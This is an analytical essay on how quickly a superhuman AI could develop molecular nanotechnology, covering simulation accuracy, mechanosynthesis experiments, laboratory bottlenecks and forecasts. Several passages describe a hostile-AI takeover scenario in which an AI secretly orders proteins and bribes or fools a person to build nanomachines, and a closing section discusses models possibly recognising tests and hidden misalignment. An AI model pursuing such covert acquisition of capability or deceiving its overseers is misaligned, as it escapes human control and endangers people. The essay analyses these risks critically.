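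A learned force field is normally no more accurate than the DFT calculations it was trained on, and it can be much worse on arrangements of atoms unlike those in its training data. Deng and colleagues found in 2025 that three widely used force fields systematically underestimated energies at surfaces, around defects and for atoms partway through moving from one site to another. The training data came mostly from atoms near their resting positions. A little extra training on the right kind of arrangement corrected much of the error, but this requires knowing which arrangements to add.

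Learned functionals are meant to make DFT itself more accurate. In 2025 Microsoft researchers introduced one called Skala, trained on results from more accurate methods such as coupled cluster theory. On a standard test of the energy needed to split small molecules into separate atoms, its average error was about 0.05 electronvolts, close to chemical accuracy. The largest set of training data released with the project covers elements only up to argon (element 18), so it excludes germanium (element 32), which holds the carbon pair in CBN's tool.

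Mechanosynthesis is a hard case for all these methods because they are least reliable at predicting which bond will break, which is what a designer most needs to know. When a bond stretches until it breaks, the two electrons that formed it separate, and the usual approximations often give the wrong energy for the half-broken state. A tool without its iodine cap causes similar problems because it is a radical, a molecule with an unpaired electron. The tool then presses against a surface that few training sets include.

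### Two bonds of almost equal strength

When CBN's germanium tool withdraws from bare silicon, the carbon pair's bond to germanium competes with its new bond to silicon. Blue and colleagues calculated that the germanium bond takes 5.213 electronvolts to break and the silicon bond 5.184. The difference of about 0.03 electronvolts is smaller than chemical accuracy. Errors in the energies of two such similar bonds may partly cancel, but the difference is still too small to base a prediction on safely, and Blue and colleagues write that it complicated theirs.

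Taken at face value, the figures imply that the carbon should have stayed on the tool, because the bond to silicon is slightly weaker. But about half the time it stayed on the surface.

The other common outcome, in which the tool pulls out a silicon atom, is hard to predict from bond strengths alone. A surface silicon atom has three bonds to its neighbours, each taking 2.2 to 2.6 electronvolts to break. Together they take at least 6.5 electronvolts, more than either of the carbon pair's bonds. But if they break one after another, the tool only has to overcome one at a time. Whether they do depends on how the atoms move as the tool withdraws and on exactly where the tool touched the surface.

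The redesigned tool, with carbon in place of germanium, has a much wider margin. The bond holding its carbon pair takes 5.488 electronvolts to break, which leaves a margin of 0.3 electronvolts, about seven times chemical accuracy. Even a fairly poor calculation would correctly show which of the two energies is larger. The tool removed silicon every time, as the chemists had expected.

This is a real success for theory, because the chemists used a simple calculation to decide what to change and the change worked. But they also relied on earlier experiments. The strengths of the two carbon bonds suggest that the new tool will keep its carbon, but they don't show that a silicon atom will come away with it. The chemists expected the silicon to come away partly because they had seen this happen with the germanium tool. They had also shortened the tool's legs, so the experiment doesn't show how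 much of the improvement came from changing the one atom.

On hydrogen-covered silicon, the same two bonds compete, yet the germanium tool leaves its carbon on the surface more than 90% of the time. Cowie and colleagues' simulations offer a plausible explanation, but a designer would not have known from the two bond energies alone that the hydrogen coating would make so much difference.

Cowie and colleagues also calculated that the four-carbon chain they believe they built is more than 2 electronvolts lower in energy than any other arrangement they considered. Ordinary DFT errors are too small to reverse that ranking. The calculation is good evidence that the chain will last once it exists, though atoms do not always reach their lowest-energy arrangement.

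### The argument that experiment is unavoidable

An AI that relied on calculation alone would have to use uncertain models that build on one another. Suppose an AI is designing a protein machine that responds to an electrical signal and places small blocks. It has to predict the protein's folded shape, then its electrical behaviour in that shape, then how it moves when the signal arrives, and then how the moving part affects the block. Each prediction starts from the previous one, so the errors accumulate. AI now predicts many folded shapes very well, but that does not make the other steps easy.

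The equations also omit many of the relevant facts. A calculation on silicon usually assumes a perfect crystal, whereas a real piece has impurities, steps and missing atoms in unrecorded places. CBN's tools land on the surface in several positions, and some stop working for unknown reasons. Even with an exact solution of Schrödinger's equation, an AI would not know which of these defects, positions and failures had occurred in a particular microscope.

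Other problems come from laboratory practice. Moriarty's attempt to work with diamond failed because of problems with preparing surfaces and repairing tips, before it reached the predicted reactions. According to *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*, no published experiment has directly followed up Freitas and Merkle's 2008 study, which described a minimal set of tools for building diamond. An AI that had read every laboratory manual would anticipate many such difficulties, but manuals cover only what people have already tried.

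Experiments also turn up things nobody was looking for. When Blue and colleagues removed two silicon atoms from neighbouring rows, the atoms left behind formed a new pair across the gap between the rows. The group says it found some of its structures opportunistically. Calculation then helped to identify them, which is easier than predicting them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects a superhuman AI to master nanotechnology, conceded in *Is Molecular Nanotechnology “Scientific”?* that nobody had calculated the construction and behaviour of a whole nanofactory atom by atom. The argument that one is possible therefore rests on qualitative reasoning, which he accepted sometimes goes wrong even when it starts from the best available theories.

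### Designing around what cannot be predicted

Drexler answers that a designer doesn't have to predict everything. An engineer can build a bridge without being able to calculate the strength of an arbitrary heap of scrap metal, because she chooses standard beams and makes them several times stronger than the load requires. Likewise, a molecular designer needs only some structures that are predictable, useful and possible to build.

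Drexler calls the method exploratory engineering. As quoted in Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009), he describes it as similar to the conceptual design stage of ordinary engineering, but with the purpose of finding out what future tools could make. The method is used to set lower bounds on what a future technology could do. According to a passage from his book *Radical Abundance*, collected in Goodreads' *Radical Abundance Quotes*, its goal is "confident knowledge" rather than the competitive products sought in ordinary engineering. An exploratory engineer can therefore accept a part that is heavier, slower or less efficient than the best possible one, as long as it is easier to be sure that it would work.

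Relying on calculation works well when the designer can leave a margin for error. If DFT may be wrong by 0.2 electronvolts, the designer can require a calculated difference of 0.9 electronvolts between the barriers to the right and wrong reactions, instead of 0.7. The wrong reaction then occurs less than once in a trillion attempts even if the calculation is off by the full 0.2. Fewer reactions meet this stricter requirement, and Smalley and Drexler already disagreed about how many reactions would be acceptable.

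Designers can also gain confidence by having several designs for each subsystem. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* repeats Drexler's example of a machine with five essential subsystems: a motor, a power supply, a vacuum pump, a pressure sensor and a gas-tight wall. Each subsystem has ten plausible designs. If every design independently had a 50 per cent chance of working, a machine made from one design for each subsystem would have only a 3 per cent chance of working. But the chance that all ten designs for a given subsystem fail would be about one in a thousand, so there would be a 99.5 per cent chance that at least one combination works.

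The weak point is the assumption of independence. If friction is much higher than Drexler thought, it may spoil all ten motors. If each subsystem has a 10 per cent chance of a flaw that affects all its designs, the 99.5 per cent falls to about 59 per cent. The calculation also shows only that a working machine probably exists somewhere among 100,000 combinations. That is good support for a claim about what physics permits, but anyone who wants to build the machine needs to know which combination to use. If they can test each subsystem separately, they should need only about ten tests on average, two for each. If they can test only complete machines, they may need many more.

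Richard Jones found no obvious errors in *Nanosystems* that would quickly invalidate it, but in Soft Machines' *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems* he complained that many vital components remained "black boxes". This also seriously limits calculation, since nobody can simulate an unspecified part. In the discussion below the post, Chris Phoenix argued that for many applications the choice of chemistry mattered less than the ability to do engineering design. Moriarty replied that every system proposed for mechanosynthesis would have surface problems like those he had found with diamond. CBN's results support Moriarty on this point, because the same tool behaved very differently once hydrogen covered the silicon.

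Rockets are a favourite precedent for exploratory engineering. The physics of rocket propulsion was well understood in the early twentieth century, and calculations correctly showed that a rocket could reach space long before anyone could build one large enough. But the calculations did little to reduce the testing needed to make the engines work. The F-1 engine, which powered the first stage of the American Moon rocket, suffered from violent pressure waves that nobody could predict from theory, and its engineers ran about 2,000 full-scale tests to cure them.

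Protein design is a more encouraging precedent. *Protein engineering*, a review of the field's first four decades, points out that designers succeeded without solving the classical folding problem, which meant computing all the forces and the whole path by which a protein folds. They avoided that calculation, much as Drexler had said they could. But the programs they now use were trained on more than 200,000 protein structures that scientists had measured. Mechanosynthesis has no comparable data. Its published record consists of four operations and several hundred trials, all on silicon. An AI could generate unlimited simulated data, but the data would share the errors of the simulation method.

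Wide margins are also easiest to find in designs for machines that cannot yet be built, where they are least useful. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015* (2015), Drexler said that hard nanotechnology is simple to design but cannot yet be made, while soft nanotechnology is fairly simple to make but difficult to design. The designer of a finished factory could choose from a very large range of stiff parts and well-separated reactions. The designer of the first machine is limited to what today's chemists and microscopes can produce, and may have to accept two bonds only 0.03 electronvolts apart. Drexler also observed that trial and error tends to beat computational chemistry in drug discovery. He expected early molecular machines to help by letting researchers test a design almost as soon as they had made it.

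### Checking a proof and checking a machine

An AI that can check its own work can try a huge number of ideas, discard the ones that fail, and confirm when one works. Recent progress in mathematics shows how powerful this can be. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its mathematics library, certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

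No such checker exists for a machine that nobody has built. A computer can confirm that a program solved the equations of DFT correctly, but not that those equations describe a particular tool on a particular surface. Quantum mechanics does provide one rigorous check, since the energy calculated from any trial wavefunction is never below the true lowest energy. But a designer needs differences between energies, such as the height of a barrier, and subtracting two energies that may each be too high by an unknown amount does not put a limit on the true difference.

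An AI can still check some of its work without a laboratory. It can compare a fast method with a slower, more accurate one on a small group of atoms. It is also well suited to finding better functionals, which is partly a mathematical problem, because it can test them against thousands of existing measurements. Even imperfect predictions would save a lot of laboratory work. If ten out of 1,000 candidate tools would work, and a simulation keeps eight of those ten while rejecting 95 per cent of the bad ones, about 57 candidates remain. Roughly one in seven of these works, compared with one in a hundred at the start.

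Doing without experiments altogether is much harder. If a first machine needs 20 new reactions and the AI's prediction for each has a 90 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all 20 are right is only 12 per cent. On average two would be wrong. The AI could find and replace them if it had a laboratory, but otherwise it would not know which they were.

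## How much time a superhuman AI would save

An AI with a laboratory could find and replace its wrong predictions, but every test takes time. Eliezer Yudkowsky once suggested that going from ordering proteins to building advanced molecular machines might take about a week. Titotal, the pseudonymous computational physicist who wrote *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, guessed in 2023 that nanofactories were at least 60 years away, if they ever came. The estimates differ so much partly because titotal was extrapolating the current pace of human research, whereas Yudkowsky had in mind an AI that thinks a million times faster than a person.

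### The fast view

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky outlines how an AI with little more than an internet connection might start building nanotechnology. It would email DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins to order, then bribe or persuade somebody to mix the proteins in a beaker. The proteins would assemble themselves into a crude factory, which would build the nanomachines. In a version he published in 2008, the crude system takes instructions from sound waves played into the beaker and builds a series of better systems, ending in molecular nanotechnology. He estimated that this would take about a week once the AI could predict how proteins fold.

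The one-week estimate leaves almost no room for failure. Some suppliers at the time advertised delivery within 72 hours, so a week allows two orders, one of which would have to work. The AI would have plenty of time to prepare, since a week at a million times human speed is equivalent to more than 19,000 years of thought. Once the crude system existed, the AI could use it to run further experiments without waiting for deliveries.

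Yudkowsky calls the outline a "lower-bound model" because he thought of it himself and expects a much more intelligent AI to find something at least as good. That expectation is reasonable if the outline would work. If it would not, the AI might still find another way, but we couldn't use the outline to estimate how long that would take.

In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write that nanotechnology seems "mostly like a cognitive challenge". They don't expect the testing phase to be very long, but they give no timetable. They call this a best guess, and say that the first AIs smarter than humans might not manage it and that the book's argument does not depend on it.

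*Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, on the same site, concedes that minds thinking a thousand times faster than ours would not necessarily invent things a thousand times faster. But it argues that thinking can often replace experiments. An AI might notice that old data already contain the answer, or run many quick, rough tests in place of a slow, reliable one. It might order one bacterium that makes a hundred drugs instead of ordering all the drugs from a laboratory. If ten theories were still plausible, it might design a device that works whichever is true.

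They give the Human Genome Project as an example of people removing their own bottlenecks. Planners expected it to take 15 years, and it finished two years early because better methods and equipment let researchers map most of the genome in the last two years. But the project still took 13 years because somebody had to develop the better equipment first, so the example is less favourable than it looks.

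Their other main example is Einstein, whose theory of gravity explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit before astronomers tested it on new data during the 1919 eclipse. A good enough thinker could have accepted the theory without waiting for that test. But Einstein needed a general law, and existing observations were enough to identify it. A designer of molecular tools needs to know how a particular molecule behaves on a particular surface, and nobody has observed most such pairs.

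Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts the effects of AI, gives a longer estimate than Yudkowsky's week. She expects a vast population of superhuman AI agents to develop molecular nanotechnology, or even near-light-speed spacecraft, "a year or two" after they take over the work of inventing new technology and improving AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes a similar but more general forecast that AI able to replace human researchers would probably compress decades of progress into years or months.

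In Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), Denain and Ho quote Cotra's estimate and find it quite plausible that AIs would improve very quickly once AI research was automated. But they point out that almost nobody has worked out how hard the resulting technologies would be to develop. They suggest defining one technology exactly, specifying the AIs' abilities and number, and then estimating how long they would take to develop it. If a billion AIs as good as top human experts could build a nanofactory within a few years, then a billion smarter ones could too.

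Denain and Ho know of only one public estimate of this kind, Damon Binder's work on how quickly robots could expand solar power. So Cotra's figure of a year or two is a judgement about what a huge supply of skilled labour can achieve in general. It may be right, but nobody has shown that it applies to the specific steps towards a nanofactory.

### The case for years of laboratory work

The most direct reply to Yudkowsky is *Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence*, a 2023 forum post. It accepts that a superhuman AI could learn from much less data than people need, but argues that it would still need some. To design a new kind of molecular machine, the AI would need experiments on the specific parts it meant to use, as well as prototypes and detailed reports of how they failed. This would require well-equipped laboratories and skilled staff, at least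 until robots can do the same work.

Electronics is an obvious counterexample, because an experienced engineer can design a complicated circuit board that works the first time. The author answers that the engineer uses chips whose behaviour manufacturers have already measured and described, and that no such catalogue exists for the parts of nanomachines. This is a good answer, and it also suggests that once a laboratory had characterised a few dozen reliable parts, later machines might need far fewer tests than the first.

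Yudkowsky replied that the same kind of argument would have led people in 2008 to say that even a superhuman AI could not predict how proteins fold. Some people did tell him that, and he thought predicting folding was the hardest step on the way to nanotechnology. Then AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind program that is far from superhuman in general, predicted the structures of most natural proteins.

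His reply is a reason to be wary of declaring a scientific problem too hard for AI. But AlphaFold learned from structures that experimenters had spent nearly fifty years measuring, while an AI working on mechanosynthesis would first have to collect most of the data itself.

Other critics doubt that existing papers could fill the gap. The papers come from different laboratories, with different instruments and technicians, and their results fit many possible explanations of how matter behaves at the nanoscale. A superhuman AI might list them all without knowing which one is true. Some published results are also wrong, and a reader who cannot repeat the experiments has to guess which. An AI would probably be much better than people at noticing that two papers conflict, but it could not always tell which to believe.

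In one online exchange, a supporter of the fast view imagined 10,000 of the best human scientists and engineers, immortal and with perfect memories, thinking for a billion years. They could use a large but limited amount of computing power but could not run any interesting experiments. He thought they would have about a 40 per cent chance of working out how to build molecular nanotechnology. His opponent answered "absolutely not", and compared the task to guessing how many fingers someone is holding up behind their back. The opponent was running a company that was trying to develop Drexler's technology, so he believed it was possible, but he doubted that anyone could work out how to build it by thought alone.

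Titotal's objections are more practical. A program learning the board game Go can play a hundred thousand games a minute, but people in a laboratory have to order parts, wait for deliveries, prepare samples and maintain equipment. They also spend much of their time finding out why the last experiment failed, which may be because a colleague contaminated the samples. Robots might take over all of this work, but somebody would first have to build the robotic laboratory without nanotechnology. Titotal was considering only the next decade or so and assumed that AI would not improve explosively, so these objections are weaker against the AI that Yudkowsky describes.

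Some of the difficulties in Yudkowsky's outline would also disappear for an aligned AI. He was describing a hostile AI that has to work in secret through one person who has been fooled. An AI working openly for its users could have the best microscopes, thousands of chemists and as many deliveries as it liked, though it would still have to wait for the results.

### Counting the rounds

A simple model shows what the two sides disagree about. If experiments have to follow one another, the total time is

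T = N × t + C

where N is the number of rounds of experiment that must happen in sequence, t is the length of each round, and C is the time needed for construction. The first part, N × t, comes to:

| Rounds in sequence | 3 hours each | 3 days each | 1 month each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 hours | 1 month | 10 months |
| 100 | 12 days | 10 months | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 4 months | 8 years | 83 years |
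| 10,000 | 3 years | 82 years | 830 years |

Cotra's two years would allow about 240 rounds of three days or 5,800 rounds of three hours, if construction took no time. Nobody knows how many rounds a nanofactory would need. CBN's 197 attempts to place a carbon pair mostly repeated one experiment, so they count as very few rounds. Its redesign of the germanium tool is a better example of a full round, because the chemists had to see what went wrong, make a new molecule and try again. Making such a molecule can easily take weeks.

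Running experiments in parallel saves a lot of time within one step. If a step has 100 candidate tools and only one works, testing them one at a time takes about 50 rounds on average, while a laboratory that can test all 100 together needs one round. If a first machine needs 20 new reactions, and each takes five successive designs at a month per design, one team working on them in order would take over eight years. Twenty teams working at once would take five months.

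Running experiments in parallel works less well when one step depends on the result of another. To begin the second step before the first is finished, a laboratory must prepare for every possible result. If each step has 100 candidates, covering two steps at once means testing 10,000 combinations, and covering three means a million. An AI with good judgement could drop most of these, but it would still have to guess. The number of dependent steps therefore affects the timetable more than the total number of experiments does.

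Better judgement also reduces N, but only up to a point. If each design has a 5 per cent chance of working, 20 dependent steps take about 400 rounds on average. At 50 per cent they take 40, and at 90 per cent about 22. A designer who was always right would still need 20 rounds if every step had to pass a test before the next began. The AI could skip some of those tests, at the risk of building on a mistake.

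Construction can take longer than the research. A microscope that placed a pair of atoms every second would take 16 years to build a machine of a billion atoms, and a factory that took a month to copy itself would need over four years to multiply to Drexler's scale. Thinking can shorten construction too, because a better design may need fewer atoms. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, *Nanosystems* sketches a robot arm with millions of atoms, but a later atom-by-atom design for a similar device needed only 2,596. A microscope that placed one pair an hour could in principle place that many in 54 days. Nobody has shown that the smaller device would work, and an arm is only one part of a factory, but clever design could save years of construction.

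### The part that does not speed up

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that making one part of a job faster helps less and less, because the other parts come to take up most of the time. If a share f of the work cannot go any faster and the rest goes s times faster, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

S = 1 / (f + (1 − f)/s)

If f is 30 per cent, doing the rest ten times faster makes the whole job 2.7 times faster. Doing the rest 10,000 times faster makes the whole job 3.3 times faster, which is about the limit however intelligent the AI is.

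Forecasts that simply divide development time by the AI's speed leave out the work that cannot be sped up. *The future will be weirder than that*, for example, estimates that superhuman AI working 100 times faster could develop in about five years what would otherwise take 500. Development would take about ten years if 1 per cent of the work could not be sped up, and about 55 if 10 per cent could not.

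The same calculation shows how bold the fast view is. Suppose titotal is right that people would need 60 years. If 30 per cent of that time cannot be shortened, the work would take 18 years even with infinitely fast thought. An AI could finish in two years only if no more than about 3 per cent of the time could not be shortened, and in a week only if no more than 0.03 per cent could not.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept the arithmetic. They compare it to a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours of riding a horse to the shop and back. A car ten times as fast cuts the trip to an hour and 12 minutes, which saves a lot of time but doesn't make the whole trip ten times faster. They reply that a clever shopper would find a way to spend less time in the shop.

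This answer is partly convincing, because Amdahl's law treats the slow share as fixed, and a researcher can reduce it by changing methods. Habit and cost also cause much of the waiting in a laboratory. A robot that works all 168 hours of the week could do about four times as much as a person who works 40, without any new science. But some delays come from the materials. For example, after opening an ultra-high vacuum chamber, researchers usually have to bake its walls for a day or more to drive off water.

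### What AI has changed so far

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides some evidence about how many experiments an AI would need. It measures experimental taste, which it defines as the ability to reach a good result with little experimental computing. Jaffe and Sherburn gave 20 AI models eight open-ended problems in AI research and recruited 24 human experts to attempt the same problems. A researcher who reached an expert's score with half as much computing, counting only experiments that have to run one after another, would have twice the expert's taste.

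Jaffe and Sherburn measured the efficiency of the leading models against the best expert attempt at each problem. They found that it had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

This is close to a measurement of N for one kind of research. If an AI needed half as many rounds as the best human experts, a programme of 1,000 three-day rounds would take about four years instead of eight. If the AI's efficiency went on doubling every three months for another year, it would need 1/32 as many rounds as the experts, and the programme would take about three months. But no one has yet shown comparable gains in surface chemistry, where the tool may have broken or a molecule may have landed at an angle. An experiment in AI research is a computer program that runs as written and gives results that are easy to read, and the models' training data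 included an enormous amount of similar work. The trend also cannot continue past the point where every remaining round depends on the one before.

AI seems to be weaker at choosing which research to do. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals and compared their answers with experienced researchers' preferences. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. The researchers agreed with each other about 77 per cent of the time, so the test has a fairly low ceiling. It also measures agreement rather than whether the chosen research succeeds. But a group deciding between proteins and scanning probes would need this kind of judgement, and a wrong choice could delay it by years.

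AI is already very good at the computing side of research. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* (2026) reports that the Anthropic model, given up to 12 hours per task, improved on experts' programs in 86 of 100 scientific coding tasks. Better programs make simulations faster and sort candidate tools with less computing, but they do not shorten the time it takes to make a molecule or clean a surface.

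As AI produces ideas and calculations faster, later stages such as testing become the bottleneck, as Amdahl's law predicts. A stronger AI that only produced more ideas would add to the backlog of untested ones.

Automated laboratories are the most likely remedy, since they reduce t. In 2020 Burger and colleagues at the University of Liverpool described a mobile robot that carried out 688 experiments in eight days, or one every 17 minutes, while searching for a better catalyst. It moved between ordinary laboratory instruments and chose which experiments to do next. But every experiment used the same few operations, such as weighing powders, adding liquids and measuring the gas that came off. A robot that had to invent a new way of preparing a surface would need much broader skills.

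Interpreting the results can also be the hard part. In 2023 researchers in Berkeley, California, reported that their automated laboratory had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. Other chemists disputed many of the identifications, arguing that the software had misread the X-ray measurements. The closest thing to an automated laboratory for mechanosynthesis is still the microscope at Oak Ridge, and it needed a person to repair its tip.

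Proteins are much better suited to fast, parallel testing than rigid solids. One test tube can hold billions of different proteins, and experimenters can pick out the few that stick to a target. Cells make a protein within hours, though a newly designed gene usually takes days to arrive after it is ordered. Protein research could therefore go through many rounds of testing in a year, each with a huge number of candidates. This supports the first half of Yudkowsky's outline, in which an AI designs protein machines that work. It gives little support to the second half, the step from protein machines to stiff, dry ones, because nobody has a fast test for that step.

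On this evidence, a superhuman AI with laboratories willing to work for it would probably save decades compared with the present pace. Finishing a nanofactory within two years would require a short sequence of steps that each depend on the last, rounds of experiments that take hours rather than weeks, and a small first machine that copies itself quickly. Nothing known rules out any of these, but all three would have to be true. Finishing in a week would require the AI to get nearly everything right without testing it.

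### The record of forecasts

Supporters of molecular nanotechnology have a poor record of predicting when it would arrive. In 1995 Drexler and six other futurists made forecasts for the following thirty years. Drexler expected that by 2026 people would have complete assemblers, be able to revive patients frozen after death, and have copied human minds into computers. When somebody later scored the seven, he came last. He had been right about some other things, including a worldwide hypertext system, which he predicted in 1986 would exist within a decade. He has since largely stopped giving dates.

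Titotal cites an even more optimistic forecast from 1999, in which Yudkowsky guessed that molecular nanotechnology would arrive by 2010. The Nanofactory Collaboration expected to have demonstrated mechanosynthesis, programmed assembly of complex structures and large-scale parallel assembly by about 2023, with commercial nanofactories by 2030. By the middle of 2026, CBN had demonstrated mechanosynthesis on silicon instead of diamond and had begun programmed assembly with patterns of up to 18 carbon atoms, but parallel assembly had not begun.

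These forecasts assumed that people would put serious effort into the work, but for a long time hardly anyone did. Titotal notes that the Nanofactory Collaboration had much less money than it wanted. The forecasts might therefore have failed for lack of effort rather than because the chemistry was harder than expected, and a large population of AI researchers could supply that effort. But CBN was well funded and still progressed far more slowly than the schedule, so the advocates probably underestimated the difficulty as well.

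Sceptics have made mistakes too. Titotal wrote in 2023 that research on diamond mechanosynthesis was "fairly dead", and pointed out that its supporters had not managed to deposit even a few carbon atoms on diamond. Less than three years later, CBN was routinely placing pairs of carbon atoms on silicon. Titotal was right about diamond, which nobody has tried again, and had acknowledged that a new technique might revive the field. But CBN had been working on its project since at least 2019 and had published almost nothing about its results, so a lack of papers is weak evidence that nobody is making progress. The estimate of 60 years is still untested, but it was based on a pace of research that was already out of date.

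Forecasts of AI have mostly underestimated its progress, even those made by superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events. When a test of difficult mathematics called FrontierMath appeared in November 2024, the best models solved fewer than 2 per cent of its problems. A month later OpenAI reported a score of about 25 per cent for its o3 model, and two years after the test appeared, Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

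Nanotechnology will not necessarily surprise people in the same way. AI has improved fastest on tasks such as mathematics tests, where a computer can check the answer within minutes. Forecasts of nanotechnology failed largely because laboratory work was slow, and that is the part of research AI has so far changed least.

The two records suggest that superhuman AI may come sooner than most people expect, while nanotechnology takes longer than its supporters expect. The order matters because an AI would start from the results of experiments people have already done. An AI that arrived in 2050 might have dozens of reliable reactions and reloadable tools to work with, while one that arrived in 2028 would probably start with little more than CBN's four operations on silicon and would have to do most of the experiments itself.

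## What a plan that relies on nanotechnology would need

How much of the technology has to exist depends on the product. The possible products range from things laboratories already make to machines nobody has designed, so feasibility has to be judged separately for each one, although people often argue about it as a single question. An AI that started with only four operations on silicon could still be useful if its users wanted a modest product.

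### Four kinds of product

| Product | What must already work | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Small devices built on a surface | A few reliable reactions, clear images and some way to fix mistakes | Strong: laboratories have put single phosphorus atoms at chosen sites in silicon, and CBN has drawn patterns of up to 18 carbon atoms |
| Better chips, materials or sensors | Large arrays of probes working in parallel, or self-assembling molecules that do the job | Mixed: good for designed proteins and folded DNA, but probe arrays exist mainly as plans and components |
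| A general nanofactory | Many more reactions, reusable tools, solid parts, bearings and motors that run, and the ability to build a second factory from supplied materials | Calculations and simulations; cells copy themselves, but with soft parts in water |
| Machines that work, and perhaps multiply, in the open environment | Most of the above, plus a power source, navigation, protection from water and dirt, and a way to stop the machines; to multiply, they must also find and digest raw materials | Bacteria do much of this, but nobody has a detailed design for a rigid machine that could |

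Some products in the second row would be much harder to make than others. Suppose a chip needed a billion devices, each with ten atoms placed individually. A million probes, each placing one atom a second, would finish in under three hours. The same probes would need about 1.6 billion years to place the atoms in a gram of carbon. A plan that needs a better chip or sensor might therefore not require machines that copy themselves, provided that errors were rare enough. Producing tonnes of a new material would require them, unless living cells or ordinary chemistry could make it.

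Nanotechnology is feasible in the sense of the first row, but the last row may still have almost no support. CBN's results raise the odds of a nanofactory somewhat, because the chemistry could have failed and didn't. They provide no evidence about whether a bearing would run for a month or a machine would survive rain.

A plan that relies on nanotechnology would need machines that seek out one kind of object, act on it and stop on command. Supporters often cite bacteria, and they are right that physics allows tiny machines to live and multiply outdoors. But bacteria grow wherever they find food, so they are not an example of the machines a plan would need.

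The most dramatic plans need what the last row describes. In these plans, one group quickly changes the situation across the whole world, whether or not anyone else cooperates, so its machines must reach places it doesn't control, even if a factory makes all the copies. Arbital's brain-scanning device is less demanding because its operators would choose where to use it, though it would still have to work in wet tissue. Yudkowsky has said that the task he thinks would be easiest to align is simpler than his usual example, but he has chosen not to name it, so others can't tell which row it belongs to.

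### What an aligned AI could do openly

A hostile AI would have to get its experiments done in secret. *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* argues that the people who control the best laboratories could therefore delay it by years, with a little cooperation from the rest of the world. An aligned AI would depend on the same laboratories, but its users would be trying to help it.

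Money would probably not be the main obstacle. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a critic's list of Anthropic's recent actions, which includes deals for $500 billion of computing power. One per cent of that would pay for about 30 projects the size of CBN's. People who can run an ultra-high vacuum microscope are harder to find, and training them takes time. The AI could help by writing procedures, monitoring the instruments and explaining failures. It could also test each part before designing the next and show its designs to outside experts, neither of which a hostile AI could safely do.

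An aligned AI does what its legitimate users intend, so its users have to agree on what they want. A company's board, staff and government may disagree about a project meant to change the world without its consent. Hundreds of chemists and suppliers would know something about the project, and some might refuse to take part. A government that learned what the AI could do might take over the project.

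Other governments would probably find out about the project too. The people Open Philanthropy interviewed thought a sudden jump in dangerous capabilities was extremely unlikely to surprise anyone watching the field closely, unless it came from a secret programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project. They disagreed about how plausible such a programme was. Chris Phoenix suggested that one country might use force to stop another from getting the technology. A group could work in secret to try to avoid this, but it would then lose much of the help and outside scrutiny that made its position better than a hostile AI's.

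Open work also takes time, and rivals would use that time to improve their own AI. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) notes that this happened while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for a slowdown. Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster.

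If rivals have also doubled their speed, one that would have needed two years to catch up now needs one, but laboratory chemistry has not become twice as fast. A group with a one-year lead and a three-year programme would have to persuade or force its rivals to wait for the other two years. If it could make them wait indefinitely, it would have much less need for the nanotechnology. The plan makes most sense when rivals will accept a pause that everyone expects to break down eventually. The group could then use the pause to build something more lasting.

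### How far people could trust the AI

An AI that could design a nanofactory would already be extremely capable, so its builders would need to have solved a good deal of alignment before they used it. Supporters, however, want to use nanotechnology to gain more time for solving alignment.

The usual answer is that an AI that designs one kind of machine and then stops needs less alignment than one that runs the world, because it doesn't have to understand everything people value. Yudkowsky wrote in *AGI Ruin* that he would accept an AI that carried out a pivotal task with a less than 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. That standard makes sense only if the alternative is worse. A 50 per cent risk is a large improvement if doing nothing carries a 99 per cent chance of such a disaster, but a fivefold increase if that chance is 10 per cent. People who agree about the technology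 could therefore still disagree about whether to go ahead.

They would have to estimate whatever risk they accept, and current methods for doing so are poor. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody had noticed, partly because earlier Anthropic models had not turned out that way. The company also acknowledged that it might be wrong, because models might recognise tests more often than it believes, and their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they grow.

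*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), by three METR researchers, examined the argument. The researchers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one. They gave much less credit to alignment training and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. The review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing.

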